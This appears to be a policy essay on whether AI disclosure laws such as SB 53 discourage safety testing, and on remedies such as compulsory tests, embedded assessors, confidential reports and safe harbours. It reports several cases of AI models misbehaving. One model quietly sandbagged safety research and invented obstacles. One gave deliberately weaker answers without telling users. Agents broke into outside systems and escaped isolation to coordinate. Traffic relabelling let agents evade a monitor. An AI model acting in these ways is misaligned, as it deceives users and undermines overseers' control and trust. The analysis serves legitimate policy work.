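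Developers were also less open about weakening a promise than about strengthening one. The explanations did not identify 70 per cent of the weakened commitments and 52 per cent of the strengthened ones. If carelessness were the only cause, the two figures should be closer. However, an AI system did the first round of classification, and only Zhu checked it.

California's SB 53 ties compulsory testing to a developer's own framework, so weaker promises in that framework can mean fewer tests. A company may also weaken its promises because the law has made them enforceable. Zhu's figures cannot show how often either happened, because the revisions cover many subjects besides testing.

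Anthropic keeps a separate framework for legal compliance, with a list of changes for four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the texts of the first three versions, so readers can see what Anthropic says it changed but cannot check it.

### Damaging results that developers published in 2026

Walker reports that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced it would halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done poorly in safety tests. By then SB 53 had been in force for nearly nine months and OpenAI was facing criticism over the Hugging Face break-in, but it still ran the tests. The law probably did not require OpenAI to announce the failure, since it had not released the model.

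On 4 November, three weeks after the FTC's subpoena, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they asked it to help with some kinds of safety research. To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as work to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety versions and about 16 per cent in the others. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

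While under federal investigation, OpenAI looked for a fault that it could not easily repair and that outsiders were unlikely to find, and it published the results. This is strong evidence against a broad version of the deterrence claim, because in theory developers should be most reluctant to look for faults of this kind. OpenAI did have a practical reason to run the test, since it was using the model for its own research and would have wanted to know that the work was poor.

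One company's disclosure can also lead another to check its own tests more closely. During tests that Anthropic ran with a partner, a configuration error left the test machines connected to the internet, although Claude was told in its prompt that they were not. Three Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations, beginning in April. Brinsa reports that Anthropic discovered this only in late July, when a competitor's disclosure prompted it to review its own records. Anthropic then reported what it had found.

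Such openness has exposed the companies to legal action and criticism. In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of possible security incidents. Two days later, Walker notes, Florida's attorney general cited that report when asking a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. In June, Anthropic faced a backlash over one paragraph in the 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5, which disclosed that the model would give deliberately weaker answers to some requests about advanced AI development without telling the user, according to Fortune (2026). Critics objected to the design itself, but a cautious lawyer might still conclude that Anthropic should not have disclosed it.

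These examples are a biased sample, because outsiders can count the damaging results that companies published but not the tests they dropped. The examples show that fear of bad news has not stopped the leading developers from looking for it, but not how many more tests those companies would have run if nobody could have obtained the results.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Outsiders rarely see both a developer's public account and some of what it left out, but METR did for its *Review of the ‘Misalignment in high-stakes settings’ section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report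 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version. After seeing them, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is direct evidence of the second response, publishing less, and the omission made Anthropic look better than the full record did. Anthropic's motive is unclear, since detailed examples of how a model gets past monitoring could also help others get past it.

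The review counts against the idea that Anthropic avoids creating unfavourable evidence, because the company had collected the examples and let a critic see them. Other developers have accepted similar terms. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all gave METR private information for an earlier report and let it publish without their approval. All four took part voluntarily and can decline next time. The same paper warns that more detailed public reports could make developers less willing to take part, so disclosure could also deter outside testing.

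### System cards before and after SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so a researcher could compare the number of tests in each developer's system cards before and after that date. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. A small sample suggests the cards have grown. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 is more than two and a half times as long as its card for Claude Opus 4, published 13 months earlier.

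However, length is a poor measure of testing, and the growth began before the law. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic included a detailed alignment assessment for the first time, alongside its usual tests for dangerous abilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) lists more than ten evaluations of biological and chemical risks for the same model. The November 2025 edition lists many of the same tests, including ones on virology and on evading DNA suppliers' checks. Anthropic therefore had not noticeably cut these tests in the weeks before the law took effect, when it already knew the law was coming.

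At other developers, the clearest changes are in safety frameworks. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that some still lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. This does not contradict Zhu, because a fuller framework may still contain weaker promises.

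Even a complete count could mislead, because system cards list only the tests a developer published. Suppose Harrow ran 40 tests on its last model before the law and published 25, then ran 34 on its next model and published 30. Its system cards would show five more tests, although it had run six fewer. The count could also fall while testing increased, if Harrow ran more tests but reported them in fewer, broader summaries.

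Several other things changed at about the same time as the law, and any of them could have affected how much developers tested or published. Models became much better at attacking networks and working on their own, which created new dangers to test for. The European Code of Practice, which requires testing, applied from August 2025. In June 2026 the federal government restricted Anthropic's models, and in October a White House task force told the whole industry to report incidents immediately, according to Curi.

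Developers also retire tests for ordinary reasons. OpenAI said in 2025 that it updates its evaluations because older ones stop showing meaningful differences between models. If every new model scores 99 per cent on a quiz, dropping it loses almost no information. Any effect of SB 53 is also hard to date, because California's governor signed it in September 2025 and companies could prepare for months before it took effect.

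A comparison group would help to separate the law's effect from other causes, but SB 53 covers all the leading American developers. The companies it leaves out are mostly much smaller, and many published little about safety even before the law. There are also so few large developers that one company's change of policy could dominate the average.

Comparing two kinds of test within each company would be more informative. SB 53 requires developers to publish results on catastrophic risk but not, for example, on political bias. Suppose Harrow ran 20 tests of each kind before the law, and afterwards runs 30 for political bias and 22 for catastrophic risk. If both would otherwise have grown equally, the law has led Harrow to run eight fewer tests for catastrophic risk. That assumption is questionable, because new dangers may require more tests of one kind than the other. The researcher would also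 need internal records of every test that Harrow ran or cancelled. Investigators at the FTC and in California can demand such records, but they are looking for violations and have little reason to count tests.

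## Rules designed to keep firms testing and reporting

A disclosure duty discourages a test only if the developer is free to skip it, would have to reveal a bad result, would suffer more from a failed test than from a missing one, and has no stronger reason to run it anyway. Legislators can try to change any of these conditions. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) accepts that a duty to disclose results might deter rigorous testing, but still supports reporting, with protections for the companies that report.

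### Making tests compulsory

The most direct remedy is to require the test. If every frontier model had to attempt a simulated network attack before release, Harrow, the imaginary developer, could not avoid a bad result by skipping the test. The European Code of Practice already contains a general duty to test, while the American state laws mostly let developers choose their tests.

Harrow could still comply with the rule while testing poorly. Suppose its model takes over the simulated network in 40 per cent of attempts. If staff make only two attempts, there is a 36 per cent chance that both fail, and Harrow could then truthfully report that the model never succeeded. With ten attempts, the chance that all fail drops to about 0.6 per cent. The rule therefore has to specify the number of attempts, the tools the model gets and the computing power it may use. These details go out of date within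 months, so Congress would do better to let an agency set and revise them.

Compulsory tests also cost money even when the danger is remote, and they take staff away from the developer's own experiments. Officials can require tests only for dangers they already know about, so they probably would not have required OpenAI's November 2026 experiment, which found that a model was quietly doing worse work on safety research. A testing duty is a good way to address known dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, but developers could still skip exploratory research.

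### Admitting which tests are missing

A law could also make each developer state which tests on an official list it did not run, and why. Outsiders seldom notice when a developer skips a test, though failed tests make headlines. If Harrow had to disclose that it had not checked whether customers could get past its cyber safeguard, customers and journalists could ask why.

Requiring companies to disclose that they have not tested a model is cheap, but it can backfire, because a company that admits it has not tested also shows that it is not hiding a failure. The requirement encourages testing only if the public thinks much worse of an untested model than of an average one. An official list of tests helps because readers can see which ones a careful company would have run.

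Harrow could evade the duty by calling a test "not applicable" or by running a token version. Its staff might also try a test informally, dislike the outcome and record that they never ran it. Having to log each test before it begins would make this harder. Ding, a finance researcher at Renmin University in Beijing, suggests that an oversight body or outside evaluator hold compulsory, confidential logs of evaluations, to compare with what companies choose to publish. If the logs included cancelled tests, they would also show how many tests AI developers cancel, a figure that nobody studying them has had.

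### Auditors and embedded assessors

An auditor who only reads a developer's files can discourage safety testing further. Such an auditor may find a failed test but will not find a danger that nobody tested for, which gives a nervous developer another reason not to test. If the auditor can also run tests, skipping a test no longer keeps the danger hidden.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance that an audit could provide. The lowest matches the best current practice. At the next level, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information, examine the whole company and rely less on its word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, partly because an auditor cannot easily prove that the company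 has left nothing out, and even a very small change to the software can disable a safety feature. Brundage and colleagues suggest rewards for whistleblowers who report omissions.

Embedded assessors are independent evaluators who usually work in a developer's offices, with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes two trials in 2026. In March one person from METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The system monitored only traffic with a certain label, and METR found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and let it escape monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also identified a bug that had left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it less than 24 hours later.

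In July and August METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. OpenAI could also redact almost any confidential information from their report.

The Anthropic trial is good evidence that an outsider with enough access can find faults the developer missed, even in a short visit. But both companies took part voluntarily. *Embedded Assessments* warns that developers may invite assessors mainly when they expect a good report, and that a voluntary scheme exposes cooperative companies to legal and reputational risks while sparing those that refuse. It recommends that assessors be present continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Developers could redact sensitive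 information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded assessors. A law could hold them to this promise and cover competitors that haven't made it. In New York, a proposed successor to the RAISE Act would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and let regulators examine model development more closely, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

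Few organisations are qualified to assess developers, and hosting assessors is burdensome because they see trade secrets and need supervision. A developer could still influence the outcome by choosing a lenient assessor, defining the task narrowly or moving awkward conversations to channels the assessor cannot read. Assessors who stay for years may also become friendly with the staff they are judging.

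Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the accountants of American public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, or give a second auditor the same access and compare the two results. Repeat audits would be a strong check on lenient auditors, but they would require more experts, who are already scarce.

### Confidential reports

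In the earlier example of a small market of AI developers, where 40 per cent of models were unsafe, a test was worth nothing to a developer that had to publish every result. Suppose instead that developers report failures only to an agency and may publish their passes. Customers then know no more than they would under voluntary disclosure, so the test is again worth about $34 million, minus the expected cost to the developer of the official response to a failure. Developers that can test for $20 million will keep testing as long as that response costs them less than about $36 million per failure.

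This restores the reward for testing by letting customers see a biased selection of results. Laws against misleading statements can limit the bias. For example, Harrow should not be able to advertise its good biology results in a way that implies its cyber tests also went well.

Confidentiality also keeps information from competitors. Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview alerted defenders that they should prepare, but it also revealed Anthropic's progress to other developers. Ding published a model of this problem in November.

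The model has two laboratories, a sender and a rival. The sender has already tested its AI system. It alone knows whether the tests produced verifiable evidence of a dangerous ability, whether its research has reached an advanced stage, and what it would cost to prepare a warning. It cannot fake a warning, but if it has the evidence, it can choose whether to publish one. Defenders respond to a warning by taking precautions, such as repairing vulnerable software. The rival sees only whether the sender has issued a warning, then either keeps to its schedule or speeds up its next research project.

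A rival that receives a warning learns that the danger is real, which makes rushing riskier. It also has reason to think the sender is ahead, because advanced projects find dangers more often, and this makes catching up more valuable. Laboratories that are ahead lose the most if a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often than others.

In Ding's numerical example, one project in five produces evidence of danger, and 70 per cent of those projects are advanced. After a warning confirms the danger, a rival that speeds up gains 4 units if the laboratory that sent it is advanced and loses 6 if it is not. Speeding up therefore benefits the rival only if the chance that the sender is advanced exceeds 60 per cent. If the rival always sped up, so many advanced laboratories would keep quiet that the chance would fall below 60 per cent. If it never sped up, the chance would be 70 per cent, and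 the rival would gain by speeding up. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after 60.6 per cent of warnings.

Ding then adds a confidential channel that does not reach the rival. It also reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, so a confidential report reduces the probability of an accident by 2 percentage points rather than 3. If the rival speeds up after a danger has been found, the probability rises by 4 points. An advanced laboratory gets 0.25 units more from warning publicly than from reporting confidentially, but loses 3 units if the rival speeds up. It will therefore warn publicly only if the chance of the rival speeding up is at most 0.25/3, or 8.3 per cent.

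The rival settles on speeding up exactly this often. If it sped up more often, every advanced laboratory would use the confidential channel. Only less advanced laboratories would still warn publicly, and the rival would have no reason to chase them.

| | Public warnings only | Public and confidential channels |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | 60.6% | 8.3% |
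| Advanced laboratories that report a danger they have found | 18.2% | 31.3%, a third of them confidentially |
| Other laboratories that report one | 28.3% | 32.6%, all publicly |
| Fall in the probability of an accident, in percentage points | 0.024 | 0.159 |

These figures come from a model with invented inputs, and nobody has measured such an effect. Even the larger fall in the probability of an accident is small, from 3.6 per cent to about 3.4 per cent. The model also assumes that confidential reports never leak. Most importantly for the claim that disclosure rules discourage testing, the model covers reporting but leaves out the decision to test, because the sender already has its results at the start.

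Ding does not compare two compulsory rules, but the same inputs can be used to do so. If every laboratory with evidence had to publish it, the rival would always speed up and the probability of an accident would rise by 0.2 points. If every laboratory had to report its evidence confidentially instead, the probability would fall by 0.4 points. This is a reason to keep early warnings about unreleased models confidential. Confidentiality matters much less once a model is on sale, because competitors can then measure its abilities themselves.

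### The price of confidentiality

Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that New York exempts developers' incident reports from its public records law. The public therefore cannot check what the regulator does with them. If Harrow reported a serious incident and officials ignored it for six months, New Yorkers might never learn that officials had anything to act on.

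Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. An official in one state could then notice that another state had neglected a report. However, each additional reader could also leak the reports.

Kolt and colleagues would go further and share information about risks with independent experts and with other developers who contribute their own reports. Details of how a company trains its models would go only to government. Sharing the risk information would help developers learn from each other's mistakes, but on Ding's account it would also alert the competitors most likely to speed up. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing the company's name from some reports, though they admit that readers may guess it from the tests described.

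A better way to check on officials would be for the agency to publish each report once the developer has fixed the fault, or after a year at most, leaving out anything that would help attackers. People could then judge how quickly officials had acted. Harrow would still expect some embarrassment, but by then it would probably have replaced the model.

Officials may also use a confidential report to restrict or punish the company that sent it. In June 2026, OpenAI showed the government what GPT-5.6 could do and was then asked to limit the launch. A restriction may be the right response to a dangerous finding, and reporting would be of little use if it never led to one. But developers have more reason to avoid testing if they can't predict how officials will respond, or if officials might use a report in an unrelated dispute.

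Congress could allow an agency to use a report only to address the danger it describes, and require the agency to give written reasons, which the developer could challenge in court. These limits would be hard to enforce completely, since an official who dislikes a company cannot forget what they have read in its reports.

### What a safe harbour should protect

A safe harbour protects people who test or report in good faith from specified legal consequences, so a bad result exposes them to less legal risk. Outside testers need one because a developer's terms of service may forbid attempts to break its safeguards, and a researcher who tries could lose access to the model or face a lawsuit. A company could also sue an auditor whose critical report lowered its share price, so a small audit firm might refuse the riskiest clients.

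Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting testers from lawsuits and account suspensions. In return, testers would have to follow published rules, report flaws responsibly and not misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise much of this protection by contract without waiting for legislation, but a contract would not bind a prosecutor or another company.

Kolt and colleagues also propose protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting system. In the earlier example, a $20 million test was worth only $16 million to a developer when the official response to a failure cost it $40 million. If this protection halved that cost, the test would be worth $24 million and the developer would run it. The real gain may be smaller, since state laws that protected environmental audits had no clear effect on how many factories carried them out.

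A safe harbour that is too generous can make accidents more likely. In Ding's model, the safe harbour acts as a reward for warning the public. A moderate reward reduces the risk of an accident by encouraging more warnings. But without a confidential channel, raising the reward from 3.25 to 6.25 units makes the rival speed up after every warning, and the probability of an accident rises by 0.077 points instead of falling by 0.024.

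The most important exclusion is for dangers that a developer knows about and doesn't correct. Without it, Harrow could report its broken safeguard in March and then sell the unrepaired model for a year without legal risk. Harrow's protection should end after a fixed period unless it has repaired the fault or restricted the model. American law already requires lenders to take corrective action if they want to keep their tests for discrimination confidential.

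Some faults have no known fix. If Harrow finds that its model behaves well only when observed, it may have to limit the model to tasks where people check all the work. The law should count this restriction as a correction, because otherwise developers would have good reason not to look for the faults that are hardest to fix.

A safe harbour should not cover false reports either, or damage that a test does to outsiders. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The owner of a system broken into during a test should be able to claim compensation, even if the firm running the test meant well.

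People harmed by a model on sale should also keep their right to sue. Brundage and colleagues warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor its auditor is liable. They add that broad protection from liability in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

It is harder to decide whether a victim may use the developer's own report as evidence. Allowing it may leave the developer worse off for having tested, but barring it may leave the victim unable to prove that the developer knew of the danger. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the report out of court while the developer is correcting the fault, and to admit it if the deadline passes without a correction.

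### Reports at fixed intervals

Many disclosure duties apply when a developer releases a model. This timing is convenient because developers already test models and publish system cards then, but it is also when they are in the greatest hurry. If a developer must file a report before launching a finished model, managers will press staff to complete it quickly, even if the work is poor. A bad result just before a launch is also especially expensive, which gives the developer more reason not to look for one.

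A duty that begins at release often starts at the wrong time for safety as well. Like a release licence, it misses the months when only the company's staff use a model, and it may never apply to a model kept for research. Narayan notes that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were instances of an unreleased research model. They were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to communicate and worked together.

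Rules could instead require a report every three months, as the state laws normally do for internal use. Safety teams could then plan their work around a regular schedule without holding up a launch. The report would cover the models on sale and any internal model that was much more capable. Developers could wait a few months before publishing information about internal models, to avoid revealing their next product.

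Under this system, officials would sometimes have to judge a newer model by tests of an older one. That is acceptable while models improve gradually and developers build safeguards strong enough for the models they expect to have in six months. If models improved suddenly, perhaps because AI was doing most of the research, a quarterly report could be out of date by the time officials read it.

Fixed reporting dates are also easy to exploit. If each report covers a calendar quarter, Harrow could get a worrying test result on 1 April, launch the model, and earn three months' revenue before telling anyone in July. The rules therefore need to require rapid notice of severe results and a short public summary at launch, as well as regular reports.

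### One combined rule

Congress could combine these remedies in one law. Developers would have to run specified tests for known dangers, and an independent assessor could repeat those tests or add others. Developers would report severe results confidentially to an agency within five business days, and other results every quarter. At launch, they would publish a summary that included the test conditions and any specified tests they had not run. They would be protected from penalties based on their own reports for 30 days, or longer if they had corrected the fault by then.

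Harrow plans to launch its model on 1 April. The rule would apply as follows:

- On 2 March the model takes over the simulated network in four of ten attempts, and staff find a way past the safeguard. Harrow could not lawfully have skipped either test.
- By 9 March Harrow reports both findings to the agency, which warns the operators of hospitals and power grids. Competitors learn nothing from the report.
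- During March Harrow adds a filter to block the method its staff found. The assessor tries to get past it and repeats the network attack 20 times, with nine successes.
- On 1 April Harrow launches the model. Its public summary gives both sets of results and explains that the simulated network had no human defenders. It also discloses that Harrow found and repaired a weakness in the safeguard, without describing the method.
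- In the quarterly report Harrow tells the agency about its exploratory experiments, including those it cancelled.

The claim that disclosure rules discourage testing is weak in this case. Skipping the network attack test would have been unlawful, and the assessor would probably have discovered the ability anyway. Reporting it early gave Harrow time to repair the safeguard without delaying its launch. Harrow could still have searched half-heartedly for weaknesses, but the assessor might then have found one that its staff had missed.

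Suppose the filter does not work. Harrow may still launch on 1 April, because this rule does not let officials stop it. If it has not corrected the fault by 8 April, it loses its protection, and victims of an attack could use its report in court. That risk might persuade Harrow to wait if it feared ordinary lawsuits, but not if the most likely harm was a catastrophe with damages far greater than it could pay.

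Congress would have to add a licence or a power to block to prevent the launch. Either would make bad results more damaging to Harrow and so give it more reason to avoid finding them. This would have little effect on the compulsory tests, because Harrow has to run them and the assessor can repeat them. It would have more effect on Harrow's own experiments, because Harrow would know, before deciding whether to run one, that officials could hardly ignore a finding that the model deceived its overseers.
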